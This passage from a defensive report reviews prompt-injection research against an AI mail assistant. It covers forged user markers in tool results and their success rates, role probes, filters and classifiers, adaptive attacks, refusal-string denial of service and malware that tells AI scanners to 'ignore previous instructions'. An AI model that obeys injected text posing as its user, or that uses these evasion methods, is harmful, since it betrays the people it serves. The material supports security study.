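Edelman and colleagues separated the two by adding a baseline. They drew more than a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's workspace environment for each model. In the control, the user asked for the first task and, once the model had finished it, asked for the attacker's task too. In the attack, the user asked only for the first task, and the second request came inside a tool result, dressed up as a message from the user with forged markers and a user's style. Dividing one success rate by the other gives a measure of how well the impersonation worked:

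ratio = success when injected / success when the real user asks

This ratio is 22.0 / 34.8, or about 63%, for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.7 / 28.6, or about 104%, for Claude Opus 5. For Opus 5, the forged message had about the same authority as a real one. The model probably doesn't obey strangers more than users, since 100% is within the margin of error.

| Model, from lowest ratio to highest | Ratio | Injected | Real user asks |
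|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 104% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

Opus 5 had a lower injected rate than Sonnet 5, at 29.7% against 43.2%, but it also did far fewer of these tasks for the real user. Judged by the ratio of the two rates, Sonnet 5 was better at telling the user from the injected text. A developer needs both the injected rate and the ratio. The injected rate is closer to the damage that an attack of this kind would do on these tasks, and the ratio measures how much of the model's resistance depends on knowing who is speaking.

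If a model resists an injection only because of what it requests, it should stop resisting when the request is ordinary. Edelman and colleagues built a second testbed to check this, with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Any task could be assigned by either the user or the attacker. Each task required a specific tool call, so a model that did nothing got no credit. Without an attack, every model made the right call more than 95% of the time.

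With an attack, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 did the attacker's task in 100% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lower at 72.5%, but its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%, so it wasn't resistant in general. Some of the tasks, such as paying an invoice to an outside account, would do real harm if a stranger requested them. A stranger's request can look exactly like office work, so Claude Opus 4.8's 63% on AgentDojo is little reassurance for the mail assistant's developer.

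### How much the attacker was allowed to do

These figures come from a permissive threat model in which the attacker could put any text into a tool result, with no escaping of quotation marks, line breaks or other characters. The forged markers still reached the model as ordinary tokens, so the attacks didn't rely on a faulty tokenizer.

AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a structured text format that escapes some characters. With YAML restored, the attack on GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 86.6%, but the researchers didn't get it to work on Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore made the impersonation somewhat less successful, and YAML helped Opus 5 much more. Relying on YAML would still be risky, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses in role tracking,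 not the best way past YAML.

The mail assistant's developer can copy the method with little effort. They list some harmless tasks and request each one twice, once as the employee and once in an email from a test account, with the application's real escaping and encoding in place. If the assistant does the task for the employee and ignores the email, that is evidence that it tracks who is speaking. If it refuses both requests, the result is little evidence either way, and the developer should try a more ordinary task.

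### Content and structure as separate cues

The injections in these tests combined a user's style with forged markers, so the tests don't show which one fooled the models. Edelman and colleagues separated the two effects with a simpler task called "Who Said What". They gave a model a conversation, picked a short snippet that appeared only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. The model only had to answer yes or no, so the result didn't depend on whether it would carry out a task.

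In the content version, the researchers merged several real messages into one without markers between them, so a passage from a user might end up inside a tool result. In the structure version, they filled every message with random web text, which gave no hint about its author, and put forged markers around part of it.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on forged structure. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by structure alone. Few models seemed to use the safe rule. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they support the claim that models use different mixtures of cues more strongly than they support any estimate of one model's exact mixture. They are evidence against the idea that style alone determines which role a model assigns to text.

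#### A small model that changes its mistake

Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations to see how training might produce these mixtures. The tokens in user and tool messages came from different distributions, which represented different styles. The model had to continue differently after a user message than after a tool result, so its predictions showed which speaker it had inferred.

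The training had three stages. The first used mostly unmarked text and some conversations with unreserved markers, roughly like text from the web. The second used clean conversations with reserved markers. The third added messages in the wrong style and their correct continuations.

After the second stage, forged markers failed against the model but misleading content worked, and after the third stage the reverse was true. An attack that combined both worked after either stage, and its success rate fell only slightly by the end. The model's attention, the weights that show which earlier tokens it draws on, had moved from the content to the most recent role name that seemed to open a message. The model hadn't learned to check whether the marker before that name was genuine.

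This may be why newer models can do better on familiar injection tests and still accept a forged user message. The toy model is far too simple to prove that, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist forged markers, then tested both on "Who Said What" with injections that neither had seen:

| Test | Original model | Tuned on content | Tuned on forged markers |
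|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. Each copy answered perfectly on the kind of attack it had trained on, but the training barely helped with the other kind. The partial exception was a score of 36.2%, and that improvement didn't extend to the format an attacker would try first. A developer who hears that a model has been trained against prompt injection should ask which cues the training covered, and test the model on the others.

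### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 looked immune

These results may seem to conflict with two earlier ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in the Handlebars study, including those with forged markers. And on three families of open models, encoding forged markers as ordinary text removed much of the attack's power, whereas Edelman and colleagues' attacks did well with ordinary text. The three studies measured different things:

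| | Rashidi | Zhan and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the injection | A field in a user message | A tool result | A tool result |
| Forged markers | Ordinary text | Reserved ids or ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Attacker's aim | Print a code word or reveal a secret | Cause harm or steal data | Tasks that a user might request |
| Real-user baseline | No | No | Yes |
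| Models | Four models behind APIs | Open models | Mostly closed frontier models |

In Rashidi's test, the attacker's text was already inside a user message, so posing as the user gave it no extra authority in the model's hierarchy. Haiku 4.5 also ignored the instruction when it had no markers. It may have rejected the request as suspicious, or it may have kept to the developer's task, and without a baseline we can't tell which. Its zeros show that those requests failed, but they don't show that it would recognise a forged user message in a tool result. Edelman and colleagues didn't report results for Haiku 4.5.

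The conflict with Zhan and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their defence weakened the attack but didn't stop it, and their forged block put the request in a fake system message. Edelman and colleagues used a convincing imitation of a user's style and a fake exchange, so the model had cues besides the markers. Reserved ids can therefore strengthen an attack a lot without being necessary for it. Their effect on Claude or GPT is unknown because outsiders can't choose the token ids those models receive.

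### Role probes as detectors

Role confusion is easier to detect than most failures of language models because the correct role of each piece of text is already recorded. The application itself put the email into a tool result. If a test can show that the model is treating part of that email as the user's words, the application can flag the mismatch and stop before the model acts.

The obvious test is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues quoted parts of earlier messages to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and asked whether the user had sent them. In 1,000 injected conversations, this detected the injection every time for both models, with no false alarms on clean conversations. But the extra questions are expensive, and an attacker who expects them can tell the model how to answer. When the tool result included such an instruction, detection fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

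A role probe avoids both problems because it reads hidden states the model has already computed and doesn't depend on the model's answer. In the same tests, it caught 100% of the injections, with or without the added instruction.

Edelman and colleagues trained their probe differently from Ye and colleagues. They used whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, filled them with random tokens, and took hidden states from every layer. The probe learned to tell tool results from everything else, although its training data contained no injections or even coherent sentences. To check a tool result, the probe scores every token and keeps the highest score, so an attacker can't hide a forged message by surrounding it with harmless text.

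The probe caught more than 99% of unseen attacks on both models, with no false alarms. It did better than probes trained directly on injections and, for each model, better than the best of more than a hundred versions of Ye and colleagues' probe. The test counted only injections that had succeeded at least once in eight runs, which is reasonable because the others did no harm.

The lack of false alarms calls for some caution because the clean set had only 2,156 runs and conversations. Even if real traffic were just like them, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 700 could still produce none in a sample that size. The researchers also read the result off a curve that covers all possible thresholds, whereas a developer has to choose one before the attacks arrive.

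Real mail may also be harder for the probe. Colleagues write to each other in the same style they use with an assistant, and some emails contain forwarded chats, so a probe that detects user-like text might flag harmless mail. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report many false alarms from probes trained on ordinary attack data. In applications like those in the training data, the probes flagged a median 80% of conversations that matched an attack but had no injection, and 98% of harmless notices in an attack's formatting. Random tokens should prevent a probe from learning many of these shortcuts, but the developer should still test the probe on a large sample of the company's own mail before letting it block anything.

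An independent comparison, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), reports much lower figures for a different version of the role probe. Gupta and Tembey adapted Ye and colleagues' method to measure how much a prompt resembled system text. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.71 on a Qwen model and 0.77 on a Gemma model. For attacks that succeeded, it scored 0.82 and 0.80, respectively.

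Their 2,000 attacks included many kinds of injection, and the outside text was part of the user's message, not a separate tool result. A probe that looks for user-like text in tool results would have had no mismatch to find. The comparison doesn't contradict Edelman and colleagues' result, but it shows that a buyer can tell little about a product's performance from the term "role probe" in its description.

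The company can run a role probe only if it can read the model's hidden states, which it can do with an open model on its own servers. If the model is behind an API, only the provider can run the probe. Anthropic already runs probes for prompt injection on tool outputs in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, so the cost is evidently manageable. An attacker who knows about a probe might search for text that keeps the hidden states looking harmless, and Edelman and colleagues didn't include such a search in their published tests.

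Even a perfect role probe would miss injections that work without confusing the model about the role of the text. A stranger's email can ask the assistant to forward a bank statement, and the assistant may comply while correctly treating the request as part of an email. The probe would also miss a fake record that makes one email look like two, the second apparently from the finance director. The model correctly treats the false message as tool output, so there is no mismatch to flag.

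## Screening the input with filters and detectors

Unlike a role probe, a screen needs only the text, so a company can use one even if its model is behind an API. In the mail assistant, the screen checks the stranger's email after the mail tool returns it and before the model reads it. The application can then pass the email on, remove part of it, withhold it or alert a person.

The options, roughly in order of how much compute they need, are a list of forbidden strings, the same list applied to cleaned-up text, a small trained classifier, and a second language model that acts as a judge.

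### Exact-match lists

The developer lists strings such as im_start, tool_response and the application's own delimiters, and a program searches the email for each one. Most of the entries come from the inventory, and the developer can add the vendor test strings that make a model refuse. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second, and clever wording elsewhere in the email can't change the result.

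If the company controls the tokenizer, encoding the email as ordinary text is still the better fix for forged markers. A developer using a text-only API is limited to lists and escaping.

Matching works best when the defender decides which strings matter. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested it on a model's output. They put three secrets in a system prompt and blocked any reply that contained a piece of that prompt. An attacking model made 15,000 attempts, and the scoring recorded no leaks. But the scoring, like the filter, looked only for exact copies, so a reply with a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and been scored as safe. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing.

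### Normalising the text before matching

An exact match fails if a single character differs, so the developer should convert disguised characters to their plain forms first. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, does this in five steps:

1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table of known pairs.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions with plain versions.
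3. Separate accented letters into letter and accent, and drop the accents.
4. Delete every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes the zero-width ones.
5. Collapse runs of spaces.

The first step needs its own table because Unicode's standard conversions treat a Cyrillic letter and its Latin twin as different characters.

Cleaning of this kind takes little computation and works very well. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), another study of AI-text detectors, inserted zero-width characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-generated. After cleaning, the rate fell to 1.0%, and 97% of the documents were byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

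Normalising text loses information. *Data interference* (2025) explains that some linguists call the common NFKC conversion "destructive" because it turns a subscript 5 into an ordinary 5, which can change the meaning. Dropping accents changes people's names, and removing zero-width spaces from Thai or Khmer text loses the information about where a line may break. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up scanned books, avoids the problem by applying its harshest conversion only to an internal copy used for comparing passages. The mail assistant can similarly search a normalised copy for forbidden strings and give the model a version with far fewer changes.

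Normalisation doesn't undo every encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for payment agents handled look-alike characters, zero-width characters and HTML character codes, but needed an extra decoding step for Base64 and for the percent codes in web addresses. Text can also have several layers of encoding, so a thorough scanner has to decode and scan repeatedly until decoding no longer changes the text.

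### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, so it can catch a familiar kind of request in wording that no list contains. It gives each new text a score, and the application acts if the score passes a threshold. *RAISED* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters. The classifier reads every tool response, and the application replaces the whole of any flagged response with a short notice. If a mail tool returns ten emails in one response, a single false alarm hides all ten.

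Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no language model and no attack, and recorded the 339 results. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A third benchmark, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and code.

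The first two columns of figures show results on AgentDojo at each classifier's default threshold. The other three show the share of injections caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. The last two rows are general models used as judges.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
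| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard looks like the best choice in the BIPIA column, but it misses nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. It also gave the maximum injection score to a message confirming a password change.

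The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but those instructions appeared as short prompts, not inside tool results. Training on them didn't help, since PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used them and 55.8% of the attacks that used new ones. Liu found no attack text shared between Horizon-Labs' training data and the three benchmarks, but that data did include instructions planted in tool responses. A classifier seems to work on inputs with the same form as its training examples.

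False alarms were more predictable. Classifiers that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, though their false alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor. The mail assistant's developer can therefore learn a lot about a classifier's false alarms by running it on a few weeks of the company's own mail.

Long documents need extra care. Many classifiers read only 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to cut a long email into overlapping windows and flag it if any window triggers an alarm. If each of N windows has a false-alarm rate p, and the windows are independent, the rate for the document is

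1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates error rates for a detector that cuts a 2,000-word document into 402 windows. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate per window would become 98% for the document, and keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per window. Overlapping windows don't produce independent errors, so the true figure is probably less extreme, but a threshold that suits short emails can still fail badly on long ones.

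### A second model as judge

A judge is a general language model prompted to answer a question. Liu's two judges received the user's request and one tool result, and had to decide whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Neither model was specially trained for this. Llama-3.1-8B's training data also predated AgentDojo, so it can't have memorised the attacks.

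The judges caught fewer injections than the best classifiers and required running a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on every tool result. What they caught depended on the question in their prompt. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Both judges are small, old models, so a current model would probably do better but cost more to run.

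A judge also reads the attacker's text, which can influence its verdict. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested this on seven models with 100 malicious scripts. Planted comments claiming that the code was safe cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, although a thousand or more such comments made some models flag more scripts. File size had a larger effect than the comments. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 KB, but only 12 to 18% of those over 3 MB. Some of the strongest models also returned garbled verdicts on heavily commented files. The application should withhold the text if the verdict is unreadable, because otherwise an attacker can pass the check by causing the judge to return a garbled verdict.

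### What screening is good for

Screening is worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it, because many attackers just copy a published attack and send it to thousands of addresses. A list or classifier stops these attacks with very little effort. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still call detectors "useful—but limited" for this reason.

Screening also leaves a record. An attacker usually needs many attempts to find an email that works, and a cluster of near misses from one sender gives the company time to react. This helps less if the attacker can download the same classifier and test emails on it privately, which is possible with most of the classifiers in Liu's table.

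Combining layers can also catch more attacks. If a list misses 40% of attacks and a classifier misses 30%, the two together miss 12%, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. Deep and colleagues found some evidence that layering helps. They combined warnings, delimiters, a pattern list and a model classifier, without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 extracted a fragment of the prompt and none extracted a secret, whereas each of these defences used alone eventually leaked nearly everything. But mistakes are often related, because an ordinary-looking request can pass every layer for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails.

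### False alarms at scale

Suppose a large mail provider screens a million documents a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter detects 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the filter would be better than nearly all of Liu's. A day's results look like this:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
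| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real, and the rest flag harmless mail. If a person spends one minute on each alert, the provider needs 21 people working eight hours a day to check them all. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

Accuracy, the share of documents the filter classifies correctly, does not show any of this. The filter is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate.

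Real attacks may be even rarer than in the example. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about 1 in 100,000.

The provider could send the 10,094 flagged documents to a more expensive judge. If the judge confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, about 86 real alerts and 500 false ones remain. That is a manageable number to review in a day, but the provider now misses 14 attacks instead of 5. Requiring every layer to flag a document before blocking it reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and letting any single layer block a document has the opposite effect.

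Manuals, bug reports and security advice cause many of the false alarms because they contain the same strings as attacks. A customer reporting that im_start appears in the middle of a chatbot's replies has to quote it. A filter can find the marker but can't easily distinguish using it from describing it. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) tested two detectors on 2,386 harmless documents of this kind, such as security papers that discuss attacks. A fast word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

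Defenses can also reject harmless text because it contains a word common in attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one such word raised refusals of harmless text by 40 to 50%, both in specially trained models and in separate guard systems. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a specially trained model refused a passage on how to make the programming tool git ignore whitespace, because of the word "ignore". In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two guard systems produced no false alarms on harmless prompts with up to three words common in attacks, while a third flagged 10.6% of the prompts with three.

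### Why a screen can't catch everything

Better detectors will reduce these errors, but two problems would remain even with a perfect list and a very good classifier.

An attacker can get the same effect with many different inputs. A filter that blocks im_start misses other spellings that a model may accept as a change of speaker, and even a filter that blocks all of those misses polite requests in plain English. Nasr and colleagues report that many of their successful attacks had no obviously harmful wording. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of normal office mail.

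The screen and the model may also receive different text. A framework that decodes HTML character codes after the check can restore a marker that wasn't there when the screen ran. A program that writes tool results in YAML may break a long line in two, so a search for the whole phrase fails. Liu found this in AgentDojo and had to identify injected results by comparing them with clean ones. A classifier also has its own tokenizer, so it can split the same characters into different tokens than the model does.

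The developer can fix much of this by screening the final text, after all decoding, and formatting it as the classifier expects. For one classifier, correctly declaring that the text was a tool result cut false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But the model can do some decoding itself, so if it can read Base64 and the classifier can't, no change to the software between them removes the gap.

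### Fixed benchmarks and adaptive tests

A good score on a fixed benchmark is evidence that a defence stops copied attacks, but it is little evidence that the defence stops an adaptive attacker, who keeps changing the attack to get past it.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested four filters against adaptive attacks. Their automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human contestants also found 123 working attacks under the strictest setting. The automated search had an advantage over a stranger sending email because it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

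In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model that could see only the defended system's replies. They tested seven defences, including the filters PIGuard, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel. The defences that resisted attack also blocked a lot of harmless text, and the rest preserved normal work but were easy to attack. Deep and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern list backed by a model classifier. It failed almost completely in round 39, earlier than anything else they tried except having no defence. A test of 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, would have missed this failure.

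The most recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 agents share notes while they looked for an injection, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The goal in each of the 100 scenarios was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. This prevents a model from scoring well merely by refusing dangerous requests. The figures are the share of scenarios in which every attack failed:

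| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstands the weaker attacker in every scenario but fails against the strongest one in a third of them. Adaptive test results therefore go out of date when better attacking models appear.

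These tests ran without Google's separate injection filters. In a smaller test with the filters on, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An existing public attack succeeded in 2, and theirs succeeded in 6 with 25 attempts per scenario. This is encouraging for the model and filters together, but the attacker was a weaker model with few attempts, and no matching test with the filters off showed how much they contributed.

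### What to ask about a vendor's figure

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a detector with 98.49% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, measured on 465 records. At that rate, the detector raised at most two false alarms, so chance could easily have halved or doubled the rate. The same rate would still produce 5,000 false alarms a day at the mail provider.

A buyer should ask the vendor for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, and for the number and kind of harmless documents used to measure false alarms. To support a claim of 1 false alarm in 10,000, a vendor needs to test about 30,000 harmless documents without a single alarm. The best test is to run the detector on the buyer's own mail and count the tasks that would have failed.

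The buyer should also ask whether the training data included the benchmark or anything generated in the same way. If the vendor reports an adaptive test, these details determine what the number means:

- What the attackers knew about the filter, and whether they could see its scores.
- How many attempts they had for each target.
- Which model helped them, and when.
- Whether an attack counted as a success when it passed the filter or only when the assistant carried it out.

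Public contests provide some outside evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Kurakin and colleagues say that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But their own attacks still worked on those Gemini models, so a vendor can't rely on the contest alone.

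### The argument that filtering is intractable

The adaptive tests don't settle whether someone could eventually build a filter that works. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter cannot exist for every model. The proof uses cryptography and concerns harmful prompts in general, but the reasoning applies equally to an email.

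It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. The standard example starts with two secret primes p and q and their product n. The puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r over and over, t times, and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

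With p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow way takes ten squarings modulo 55 and gives 16. The creator reduces 2^10 = 1,024 modulo 40 to get 24, then computes 2^24 modulo 55 in five multiplications, which also gives 16. If t is in the billions and the primes are large, the creator still needs only a few thousand steps.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A program that writes text by sampling needs random bits to choose its words, so the attacker supplies these bits and gets an ordinary prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

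The theorem has three main assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, and cryptographers generally believe they do. The filter must run much faster than the model, which is realistic because a company wouldn't want to pay to run a second model of the same size on every email. Innocent prompts must be varied enough to supply the random bits, which is true of email. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and for filters with more computing time if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a suitable public key.

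The theorem is weak guidance for anyone running a mail assistant because it says only that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues build such a model, designed to decode hidden puzzles. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning against promising a perfect filter, but it isn't evidence that models on sale today behave this way.

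The theorem therefore gives no detection rate for any product, and it doesn't rule out a filter that stops most real attacks. The adaptive tests are much better evidence on both points. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, or one that can read the model's hidden states, as a role probe does.

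## Preparing for strings that stop the system

An attacker who can't make the mail assistant follow instructions may still be able to stop it with a string that causes a refusal or a crash. If the stranger's email contains one, the employee gets no summary until someone finds the cause. This is a nuisance, but the assistant doesn't send the bank statement to anyone.

The harm is greater when companies use the model for checks, such as moderating posts, reviewing code or malware triage (the first quick sorting of suspicious files). If the software around the model treats a missing answer as "nothing found", an attacker can get a harmful file through just by stopping the check.

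### Anthropic's refusal test string

Claude can stream its reply, sending it in pieces as it writes. Separate safety classifiers monitor the stream and can stop it partway. According to an older version of Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the response then ends with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal" and no message explaining why.

Anthropic's test string let developers check that their application could handle a refusal without writing a prompt that broke the rules. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post by an AI agent called tom, compares it to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanner. People run EICAR on their own computers, but anyone could put the refusal string where somebody else's model would read it.

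Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could plant the string, including support tickets, wiki pages, logs and shared chats. One copy could cause a lasting outage, because a typical chat application resends the whole stored conversation, including the string, with every request. Anthropic warned in its guide that continuing without removing or changing the refused turn "will result in continued refusals".

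The agent tom ran into this after somebody put the string on its Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Every scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error message. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. Removing its Wikipedia task didn't help, presumably because the context stored from earlier runs still contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator then cleared the stored context and changed the software to replace the string before it reached the model.

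Some site owners used the string to keep Claude away. The blogger Aphyr, tired of spam written by language models, added it to every page of the blog. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside text formatted as code. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work.

Other uses were harder to justify. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, expected that someone could put the string in malware to prevent analysis, and Frichette cites a case of this. Frichette also points out that users could paste the string into their own sessions to stop an automated compliance check.

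Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. The string no longer appears in the version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* written for Claude Opus 4.7. The mail assistant still needs to handle refusals, because text that actually triggers a safety classifier stops the response in the same way.

### Placeholders that crash a serving engine

Image placeholders typed into a prompt can crash other serving engines as well as vLLM. Ding, Xu and colleagues explained the cause in *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference. The engine counts the placeholders, looks for the size of each image in a separate list and finds the list empty.

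In vLLM, this caused an error that no other part of the program caught. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, survived the first such request in a damaged state and crashed on the second. Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed at once. The researchers also reported the problem to several companies that run models for others:

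| Product or company | Reported | Response listed in the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Fixed |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft | August 2025 | Fixed |
| vLLM | August 2025 | Fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Hugging Face TGI, Ollama | August 2025 | No response |
| MLX | August 2025 | Not a vulnerability |
| Meta | August 2025 | "Self-Dos" |

Meta's answer apparently means that users can only deny service to themselves. That answer is reasonable for a chatbot if the person who typed the placeholder is the only one affected. The same answer doesn't work for the mail assistant, because a stranger writes the text and the employee loses the service. If many customers share one engine, a crash can affect all of them.

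A claim that a flaw is fixed also needs checking against version numbers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, credits Ding and Xu with discovering the vLLM flaw. It lists releases up to 0.19.1 as affected, so the fix mentioned in the talk was either incomplete or not yet released. In some deployments, the crashed worker stayed down until someone restarted it. OSV scores the flaw 6.5 out of 10 because it can interrupt the service but doesn't expose or alter data.

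An engine can also become unusable without crashing. OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* describes an earlier vLLM flaw in which the time needed to expand image and audio placeholders grew with the square of the input length, so an input ten times as long could take a hundred times as long. The application therefore needs a time limit as well as a way to notice crashes.

Ding and colleagues then ran an automated search for a worse kind of string, one that would leak or change other users' conversations, and found none. The search didn't use the engines' code, so this is only weak evidence that no such string exists.

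They also estimate that almost no open models use Hugging Face's option for encoding special tokens as ordinary text. According to a note on one slide, serving engines fail to start with the option on. Whoever runs the mail assistant's server should therefore update the engine and encode untrusted text separately.

### Malware that makes a scanner refuse

Malware authors first tried to persuade AI scanners that their code was safe. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype that told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but this failed against some models. Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) traces such attempts through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a script whose opening comment told AI systems that the script only generated prime numbers. The most effective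 techniques produced the attacker's preferred result in about 35% of test runs.

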